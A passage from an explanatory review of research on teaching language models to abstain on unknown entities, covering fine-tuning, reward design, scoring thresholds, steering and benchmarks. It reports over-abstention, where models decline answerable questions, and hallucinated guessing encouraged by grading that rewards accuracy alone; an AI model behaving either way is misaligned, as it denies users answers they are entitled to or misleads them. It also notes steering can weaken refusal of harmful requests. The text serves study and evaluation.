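For multiple-choice questions the two can be nearly identical. In Kang's experiment, the correct letters of the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. If the model cannot tell these questions apart, it gives them all the same probabilities $p_i$, and its average loss is

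$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log p_i$$

This is the outlier exposure loss for four classes, so ordinary fine-tuning on questions the model couldn't answer made it suitably unsure about the letter. If the question asks for a birthplace, the same training spreads probability over plausible cities, and the software picks one of them, giving the user a hallucination. The model needs a separate reply for unknown questions, which makes abstention training more like adding an extra class for outliers. For image classifiers, an extra class usually worked worse than an even spread of probability, but an even spread is not a usable answer to an open question.

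The methods also differ in what the network has to learn. An image classifier trained on dogs and cars may have no features that distinguish a raccoon, so training on outliers has to create them. Ferrando and colleagues found signals for unknown names in Gemma 2 before its chat training, so abstention training may only need to connect such a signal to the reply "I don't know". Kang's results support this, since the model abstained on new questions in proportion to their unfamiliarity. But unfamiliar trivia questions may also share topics or wording, and the experiment did not control for either.

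Fine-tuning on abstentions is therefore a form of outlier exposure with a different training target and a set of outliers specific to each model. Reinforcement learning is less like outlier exposure because it has no fixed set of outliers. For the same question, the reward can favour abstaining early in training and answering later.

### Transfer to other questions

After fine-tuning on trivia, Cheng's model abstained on 98 percent of questions about artificial entities, which researchers had made by altering the attributes of real ones. An instruction to abstain had already achieved 92 percent without fine-tuning, so the gain was only 6 percentage points. Models trained with R-Tuning abstained on 87 to 99 percent of questions that contradicted common sense or involved made-up concepts, compared with 1 to 35 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests contained no questions that the model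 should have answered, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly.

Over-abstention also transfers, as tests with answerable questions show. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before training. After their version of R-Tuning on factual questions, it abstained on 91 percent of these problems and solved 2 percent. Gao and colleagues saw a similar drop on multiple-choice science questions, from 82 to 10 percent correct. The fine-tuned models may have learned to abstain on anything that looked different from the questions they had learned to answer. Reinforcement learning did less damage. On the mathematics problems, the model trained with TruthRL abstained on only about 3 percent and solved slightly more than before training. On the science questions, KARL lowered the share of correct answers by less than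 2 points, while the three-part reward lowered it by about 10.

R-Tuning's experiments come closest to the harder test of training on some types of entity and asking about others, because they held out half of the subject areas in a set of factual questions. On the held-out areas, R-Tuning raised average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 for a model with 13 billion parameters, but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 for one with 7 billion. Probes for familiarity usually work across types of entity, which suggests that models contain the necessary information. But behaviour may transfer less well, since Gemma-4 abstained far more often when asked about people than about cities.

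### Labels that go stale

Labelling a question as known or unknown describes the model when it was sampled, but the model changes as training continues. In Gao's experiments, rewarding only correct answers raised Llama's accuracy on new questions from 38.7 to 56.3 percent. Part of the gain came from guessing on questions where the model had previously abstained, but some questions labelled unknown before this training would have become answerable during it.

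Before reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues labelled some questions unknown, then rewarded the model for abstaining on them. Their score was the share of correct answers minus the share of errors. Adding the labels raised this score from 4.5 to 11.7 points when the reward treated abstentions as errors, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 with the three-part reward. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels not keeping up with the model as it changed.

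KARL and REIN avoid this problem by updating their estimates of what the model knows from each new group of replies during training. Gao's main comparison doesn't show how much these updated estimates contribute, because KARL also uses different rewards and an extra training stage.

Any later training on new text means repeating the sampling, which can take a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to label one dataset. Companies that update their models regularly can build relabelling into the process. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for a shopping platform's business assistant. Other models review new conversations and mark requests on which a specialized model should have abstained, and developers then fine-tune the specialized model again. The share of requests handled correctly rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. However,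 only about one in eight test requests called for abstention, for reasons such as ambiguity or an unsupported function. The training labels also came from the reviewing models, which cannot directly observe what the specialized model has learned.

Adding new examples is not enough if the old ones stay in the training set. Suppose later training text covers the singer from the first table, and the model now gets her birthplace right eight times out of ten. Reusing the old "I don't know" example will then train the model to withhold an answer it has learned.

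## Choosing when to answer, abstain or search

A detector gives each question a score, but developers still have to decide which scores should stop the model from answering. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often users ask about unknown entities. It also depends on whether the system can do something other than abstain, such as search the web.

### When answering pays

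Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Let $L = t/(1-t)$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1. Answering beats abstaining when $p > (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$. Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p - pt > t - pt$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A developer who wants answers only when they are more than 75 percent likely to be right should therefore deduct 3 points for an error.

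| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score, $p = 0.6$ | Expected score, $p = 0.8$ | Expected score, $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Rescaling the points does not change the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. Reinforcement learning rewards also imply thresholds. TruthRL's rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error imply a threshold of 0.5, and the +2, 0 and −3 that Kang and colleagues used imply 0.6.

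The rule depends on the chance that the answer is right, not on whether the model has learned about the entity. Suppose a model has no facts about a real but obscure athlete, and its guess of "basketball" is right for 60 percent of such athletes. With a threshold of 50 percent, the rule favours guessing, even though the guess is a hallucination. If the athlete is invented, no sport can be right and the rule always favours abstaining. A familiarity score therefore can't replace $p$ directly, and developers have to measure how often the model's answers are right at each level of the score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can estimate its own chance of success.

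### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which corresponds to $t = 0$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this grading helps hallucination persist, and they prove that it rewards guessing. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, so abstaining is never the best choice. For example, a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

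"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, so adding a separate hallucination test may do little to discourage guessing.

Accuracy alone can mislead when models abstain at different rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8 percent correct against 20.2 percent, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining more often.

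Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, as some school exams do. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
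| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who competes on accuracy would drop it. Once each error lost a point, the safeguard raised every model's score. Stating the scoring rule also helped models without the safeguard, but they did not become cautious enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

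Besides grading, they blame pre-training, which they prove produces hallucinations about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact will be one not in the sample. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model that has only learned to imitate the text should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of questions about birthdays. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the text in a particular way. A model that later learns to abstain no longer meets that condition, so hallucination isn't inevitable.

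*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the argument about incentives. It holds that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token, so rewards can change only the style of the text. This seems too strong, since "I don't know" is also text, and reinforcement learning has made models produce it much more often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers further evidence against this claim. It gave models four-option questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and modelled them as abstaining when their confidence fell below an implicit threshold.

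A more practical objection is that models often ignore a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering incorrectly even when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for a correct answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states a penalty. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. In one experiment it cites, an explicit "I don't know" instruction caused a collapse in the share of questions Llama 3 8B answered. These results favour applying the threshold in software outside the model, where changing the penalty reliably changes the decision.

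It is also unclear which penalty to state. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, and that wrongly expanding an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong weight limit for an elevator.

### Rare unknowns and false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are about unknown entities, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

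| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Known entity | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged questions, or 32 percent, concern unknown entities. If $\pi$ is the share of unknowns among all questions, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of unknowns among flagged questions is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

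If the model answers correctly whenever it knows the entity and wrongly whenever it doesn't, answering these 140 flagged questions would give 95 correct answers and 45 errors, so each answer has a 68 percent chance of being right. Under the decision rule, abstaining gains points only if the penalty for an error is more than 95/45, or about 2.1 points. The system should ignore this detector in a pub quiz but abstain on questions about private people such as Holmen, where the penalty is far higher.

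Many test sets contain equal numbers of known and unknown entities. On such a set, the same detector would flag 450 unknowns and 50 knowns out of 1,000, and abstaining on them would improve the score if the penalty for an error were more than 0.11 points. A cut-off that works very well in the test can therefore make a system far too cautious in use.

A stricter cut-off may work better when unknowns are rare. Suppose it catches only 60 percent of the unknowns but wrongly flags only 1 percent of the knowns. With a 1-point penalty for each error, the system scores about 920 points, compared with 900 for answering everything and 850 for the original cut-off. With a 10-point penalty, the original cut-off scores higher, with 805 points against about 740.

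### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of every possible cut-off. To draw one, researchers rank the questions by detection score, let the system answer those that seem most familiar, and plot the share of answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

The ten people in the opening section's example, from Marie Curie to the singer whose first song came out last month, give the following points on such a curve. The calculation again assumes that the model is right about everyone it knows and wrong about everyone else.

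| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Score, errors cost 0.5 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 | −6 |

The system should answer eight questions when the penalty for errors is low, but only four when it is high. Unlike the AUROC, the curve changes with the share of unknown entities and the model's accuracy on known ones, so it describes a whole system on a particular set of questions.

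Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is smaller for better systems. In this example, averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives 0.16, while a perfect ranking of the same people would give 0.11. The area counts all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors that differ in seriousness, describes a generalized version that replaces "right or wrong" with an error function suited to the task, but notes that someone still has to specify how serious each error is.

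Developers can set the cut-off on held-out questions, meaning questions they used to train neither the model nor the detector.

1. Collect questions that resemble real use, with a realistic share of unknown entities.
2. Record the detection score for each question and grade the model's answer.
3. Compute the total score for each possible cut-off at the chosen error cost, and keep the best one.
4. Check that cut-off on another set of questions, because the best of many candidates usually looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.

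A developer can set a maximum risk instead of a penalty for each error, then choose the highest coverage that keeps the risk below that maximum. Checking that the risk is low enough requires a fairly large sample. If the system makes no errors in 30 held-out answers, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 answers without an error.

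### Abstaining, hedging and searching

A system can also hedge by giving its best guess with a warning. This preserves correct answers when the system wrongly flags an entity as unknown, and it suits low-stakes questions, such as which sport someone played. It works poorly if readers ignore the warning or if the guess is harmful. "He may have murdered two of his sons, but I am not certain" would have been little better for Holmen than what ChatGPT wrote. Hedging complicates scoring too, since a grader has to decide whether a hedged guess counts as an answer.

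Searching further reduces the score lost to false alarms. Let $q$ be the chance of a correct answer after a search, $w$ the chance of a wrong one and $s$ the penalty for searching, and suppose the system abstains in the remaining cases. The expected score is $q - wL - s$. The table uses made-up probabilities, with $L = 3$ and $s = 0.1$.

| Person | Chance of being right from memory | After a search: right / wrong | Score from memory | Score with search |
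|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 98% | 98% / 2% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | 5% | 80% / 10% | −2.80 | 0.40 |
| Wilson Brown (invented) | 0% | 0% / 20% | −3.00 | −0.70 |

If the detector wrongly flags LeBron James, abstaining loses 0.92 points while searching loses only 0.10. This favors sending flagged questions to a search tool, as Brzezinka's results on probes would allow. But the model can't easily distinguish Holmen from Wilson Brown before it searches. If questions like these two are equally common, searching scores −0.15 on average, which is worse than abstaining. If the chance of a wrong answer about Brown fell from 20 to 5 percent, the average would be slightly positive. So the benefit of searching depends on whether the model still abstains when the search finds nothing useful.

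Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search makes abstention less reliable. They tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models on average answered 68.8 percent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5 percent, but abstained on 47.7 percent of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7 percent. The abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent for Hermes3-3B, a small model, but hardly changed for Kimi-K2.

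Many of the searches were unnecessary. As Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. They also calculated the number of tokens per correct response, counting tokens written, tokens read and a fixed amount for each search. Across the nine models, search doubled this number from 382 to 765.

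Their unanswerable questions concern future events, false premises and missing context, not unknown names. Questions with false premises, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", are probably the closest to questions about invented entities, and correct abstention on them fell from 69.6 to 60.7 percent. Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the search results contained evidence against an answer. Such evidence is unlikely to exist for Wilson Brown, because people rarely publish pages saying that an invented player does not exist. A system could instead check whether any search result mentions the full name, and abstain if none does.

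### Why a model can hold the signal and still answer

Many models encode that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, from September 2026, investigates a similar failure in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measures a model's tendency to answer question $x$ just before the first token of the reply:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{c \in C} z_c(x) - \max_{a \in A} z_a(x)$$

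Here $z$ stands for the logits, $A$ is a set of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign agreed with the full reply in 97.6 percent of cases.

The study used three benchmarks of unanswerable questions, none of which tests whether a model recognizes unknown entities. KUQ contains questions about unsolved problems and future events, SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that lack the answer, and MuSiQue leaves out one of the documents needed for the answer. A model can recognize many of these questions from the wording or the passage, without detecting whether it has learned a name.

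The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. This can happen because the margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). If some components contribute a total of +6 and others −3, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though a probe can still detect the −3.

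To find the parts that matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate that could shut off its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to open, and separately to close, and kept the parts whose gates resisted. The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2 percent of a model's parts. The parts that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the margin.

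An up to threefold strengthening of the parts that favour abstaining lowered wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised over-abstention from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. The models had already abstained on almost a third of the answerable questions, so their problem was not simply answering too often. The labels for the parts are also a little misleading, since removing the parts that "favour answering" made the models answer more often. This happened because those parts carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

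The researchers then trained a small network to use the separate contributions of the circuit's parts to decide whether to abstain, and set its threshold on held-out data. It made the right decision for 81.4 percent of questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin did, and cut over-abstention from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The comparison favors the network, since the margin had neither training nor a tuned threshold. But a network trained on randomly chosen parts did hardly better than the margin, so the choice of parts matters. HaMI, a published detector that uses whole hidden states, reached about 79 percent. The circuit is more valuable as a partial explanation than for its gain of about two points over an ordinary trained detector.

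### Steering towards abstention

If the signal for abstaining is too weak, an obvious remedy is to strengthen it inside the model. Two studies from November 2026 tried this by steering the model with an "abstention direction", derived from the difference in average hidden states between questions it should answer and those it shouldn't.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, address unknown entities more directly. They took real questions and replaced the entity with a fictional one of the same type, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became a question about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and used 64 pairs to compute each direction. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction for missing knowledge to the activations in some middle layers raised abstention on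 fictional entities, and subtracting it lowered abstention. Directions from matched pairs worked better than those from unrelated sets of questions, which supports controlling for wording in probes too.

Adding the direction also made the model wrongly abstain more often on questions about real entities. The three directions overlapped slightly, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical directions. Even so, subtracting the direction for harmful requests made the model name an actress for a fictional film character it had previously failed to recognize. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and their test questions came from the same procedure as the pairs used to compute the directions.

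Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for one direction common to missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. Adding this direction made three models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, abstain on 78 to 100 percent of answerable questions on which they normally did not abstain. It also made them abstain on 88 to 93 percent of trivia questions from a set that had not been used to find the direction. With a random direction of the same length, the abstention rate never exceeded 13 percent. Some of the abstentions were only partial. Qwen 3.5 expressed doubt or rejected the question's premise in 88 percent of its replies, but still gave some answer in 60 percent.

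Adding the direction also raised abstention on 50 conversational openers, where there is nothing to be unsure about, from 8–14 percent to 64–90 percent. Llama 3.1 normally replied to "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with steering it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. The direction therefore seems to control withholding in general, not just doubt about facts, and adding it to every question would make a chatbot nearly useless. A system could apply it only to questions that a detector has flagged, but the detector's false alarms would still matter, and replacing the answer in software would be simpler.

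Subtracting the direction to reduce over-abstention can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Lim and colleagues found this effect even though they had computed the direction entirely from harmless questions.

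## Testing abstention on unknown entities

To set a threshold or check whether training has worked, developers need questions about entities the model does not know. A model has no list of what it has learned, so researchers use invented names, real names of varying popularity, names newer than the training data, or names that do not occur in a large searchable collection of text.

### Four sources of test entities

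Invented names make grading simple because any specific claim about a thing that does not exist is a hallucination, so the grader needs no reference answer. The hard part is finding names that look real but refer to nothing. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of models' beliefs, used 47 made-up entities, including "Rhaela Durcett" and "Dornwick Plateau". The researchers searched the web for each name and found no match. They also excluded five of their 156 candidates, four of them made up, because Llama 3.3 70B misjudged whether they were real. Excluding them may suit a study that needs the model to start with correct beliefs, but in a test of abstention it would remove the names most likely to fool a model.

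A model may also abstain on "Rhaela Durcett" just because the spelling is odd. In Brzezinka's study, spelling alone was often enough to tell invented names from real ones. More ordinary names avoid this problem, but they often belong to real people. There are surely people called Wilson Brown, and one of them may have played basketball. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, includes questions about invented animals, plants, businesses and brands, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, but someone could later open a shop with that name.

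Publishing invented names can make them less useful for testing. If a later model trains on web pages that list the names as fake, it may abstain because it has learned the list, and its score will rise even if it is no better with other unknown names. *HalluLens* therefore generates new questions for each evaluation. A model may also have learned about entities that don't exist. For example, a model that has learned about Sherlock Holmes should be able to give his address.

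Testing a model on real names graded by popularity shows whether it abstains more as entities become more obscure. Unlike tests with invented names, it can also reveal over-abstention. *HalluLens* sorts Wikipedia pages into ten levels by how central they are in the network of links between pages. It takes 500 pages from each level, and a language model writes a question and answer from one section of each page. In a checked sample, 97.2 percent of the answers were correct. Gottesman and Geva found, however, that popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows.

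Entities newer than the training data, such as the song titles Ferrando and colleagues used, have natural names and true answers that a search tool could find. But films and sporting events often have names years in advance, and later stages of training may include text from after the developer's stated cut-off. The questions also need replacing, since the next model may have learned the answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses questions whose answers changed after the latest cut-off among the models tested. These questions can be about familiar entities, so they test a model's ability to recognize that its facts may be out of date more than its ability to recognize an unknown name.

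Searching the training text gives the most direct evidence that a model was not trained on a name, but this is possible only if the developer has published that text. For other models, a name's absence from a large public collection makes it likely, but not certain, that the name was also absent from the training text. An exact search also misses variant spellings and can't separate people who share a name. A search for "Wilson Brown" would probably return many matches, none of them about the invented player, so the method works best for distinctive names.

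### How PhantomBench makes its concepts

Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen built *PhantomBench* by inventing entities and searching training text. They started from real medical, scientific and legal terms and from the names of events, places and creative works.

1. To make a term, they join parts of existing words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". They then replace half of the words in a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
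2. To make a name, they take a common pattern from one category and attach a rarer phrase from the same category. "Battle for" and "Wagner" give "Battle for Wagner".
3. They search for each result in Dolma v1.7, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalization. Any match rules the concept out. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates.
4. They use each pattern in at most 20 names, to avoid repetition.

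This leaves 62,411 concepts: 36,901 terms and 25,510 names. Two further checks tested whether any of 2,260 of these concepts exist after all. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with access to web search, classified 4.6 percent as real. In the second, it generated other ways to write each concept, and for 6.9 percent at least one of these occurred in Dolma. Excluding either group hardly changed the results.

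It is less certain that the invented concepts look real. Two people rated them alongside rare real ones on a five-point scale. Invented names scored 2.64 for sounding like a specific thing, compared with 3.62 for real names, and 3.71 for plausibility, compared with 4.29. The plausibility difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 12 real names. Some invented names, such as "Hama Battle of Fort", are visibly scrambled. Models also hallucinated slightly more about concepts that looked more plausible, with rank correlations of about 0.2, so the benchmark may underestimate how often models hallucinate about well-formed names.

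It also leaves out people, to avoid privacy problems. This limits how well its results apply to cases like Holmen's, since models can treat people differently from other entities, as Gemma-4 did in Brzezinka's tests.

### Asking whether, what, when and where

For each concept, a model gets questions such as "Is 'X' a real event?", "What does 'X' mean?", "When was 'X'?" and "Where was 'X' held?" Another model then judges whether the reply abstains. A reply counts as abstaining if it says the thing doesn't exist or expresses enough uncertainty. The table gives hallucination rates on all 62,411 concepts for six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

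| Question | Average of six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 4.8% (Qwen 3 8B) | 46.5% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| What does it mean? | 33.4% | 11.0% (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 86.7% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| When? | 22.0% | 1.4% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.7% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| Where? | 28.7% | 4.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.5% (Gemma 3 12B) |

Gemma 3 accounts for much of these averages. Without it, the hallucination rate would be about 10 percent for questions about existence and 23 percent for questions about meaning, so the gap does not depend on one model. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to invent facts when the question assumes that the thing exists. This can't be the only reason, because questions about dates make the same assumption but produced fewer hallucinations than questions about meaning. They also suggest that a question with a wider range of plausible answers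 is easier to answer without knowledge. For example, a model can build a definition of "entermolecule chemistry" from the parts of the term but can't get a date from them.

The low rate for existence questions also calls for some caution, because the wording suggests that the thing may not be real, and a model that always answers "no" would score perfectly.

### Size and reasoning

Jung and Gonen tested other models on smaller sets, for a total of 23. The results below are hallucination rates on 1,200 invented names.

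| Model | Exists? | What? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 13.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
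| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got much worse at 32 billion. The larger Llama also did worse than the smaller one, but it belongs to a later version, which may matter more than its size. On the Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 52 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 20 percent, though they have the same number of parameters. Gemini 3.6 Flash also hallucinated more than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on every type of question.

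Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated in 47 percent of its replies, compared with 90 percent for the general Gemma 3 4B. But a medical version of Mistral 7B hallucinated more often than the original, in 76 percent of replies compared with 67 percent. On invented legal terms, a legal version of Mistral 7B hallucinated in 90 percent of replies, compared with 64 percent for the original.

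DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When asked directly whether an invented thing existed, they recognized fairly often that it did not, but on other questions they hallucinated far more than most of the other models. GPT-OSS hallucinated less with more reasoning, but it ran out of space before finishing many of these replies, and the researchers counted only the finished ones. It finished about half of its replies to questions about where something with an invented name was located.

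Kirichenko and colleagues give better evidence about reasoning because they compared models before and after reasoning training. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Their main measure is recall, or how often a model abstains when it should. Reasoning training lowered recall by 24 percent on average for two models, one based on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Qwen 2.5 32B. The models often gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Longer reasoning raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse, unlike in the GPT-OSS result. The researchers also tested one model after each training stage and found that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers reduced abstention. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess.

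*AbstentionBench* tests whether models abstain in six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Model size made almost no difference. Results varied much more between datasets, from nearly perfect abstention on questions whose answers no one knows to almost none on medical questions with missing details. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem. Few of the questions test whether a model recognizes that a name is unknown to it. For example, a dosage question that omits the patient's weight is unanswerable whether or not the model has learned about the drug.

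### Selective abstention and rare entities

A low hallucination rate can mean that a model abstains on nearly everything. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same kinds of questions about common concepts, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Most of the eight models they compared abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three with the fewest hallucinations, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts than the others did, so some of their success probably reflects general caution. Some of these abstentions may be reasonable, because many common concepts, such as chemistry, have no date or place.

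They also compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which occur no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two kinds of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare concepts and 0.306 with those on common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting a different spelling. Switching from invented to rare concepts would typically move about 9 percent of a model's abstentions to a different type, compared with about 43 percent when switching from invented to common concepts.

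This is good evidence that invented names can stand in for rare real ones when comparing models or types of question, but a correlation does not show that models abstain on both at the same rate. If every model abstained on invented concepts 30 percentage points more often than on rare ones, the correlation could still be perfect. The comparison also did not check whether the answers about rare concepts were right. A developer who wants to set a threshold for obscure real people still needs to test the model with questions about them.

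*PhantomBench* tests models without web access. It reports that chatbots with a search tool often abstain correctly on invented concepts, apparently because the search finds nothing. According to the paper, search should help less with rare terms that return a few matches, or in languages with less text online.

### Counting both kinds of error

A test of abstention should report at least the share of questions that a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. The table gives these shares for five models on the Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*. The last column gives the share of answered questions that each model got wrong.

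| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.7% | 73.4% | 13.9% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have similar values in the last column, but GPT-4o gave six times as many correct answers and five times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o's share of correct answers was 21.0 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 31.7 points higher. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, Llama 3.1 405B scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.66 points (21.0/31.7).

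The table also helps explain the *PhantomBench* results. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the six main models in *PhantomBench*, and it abstained on 83 percent of these questions about real things. *HalluLens* calls such abstentions false refusals because it assumes that models have trained on Wikipedia. But a model does not necessarily learn every fact on a page it trains on. When Llama 3.1 8B did answer, it was wrong almost half the time, and the questions it declined were probably harder, so many of its abstentions were justified.

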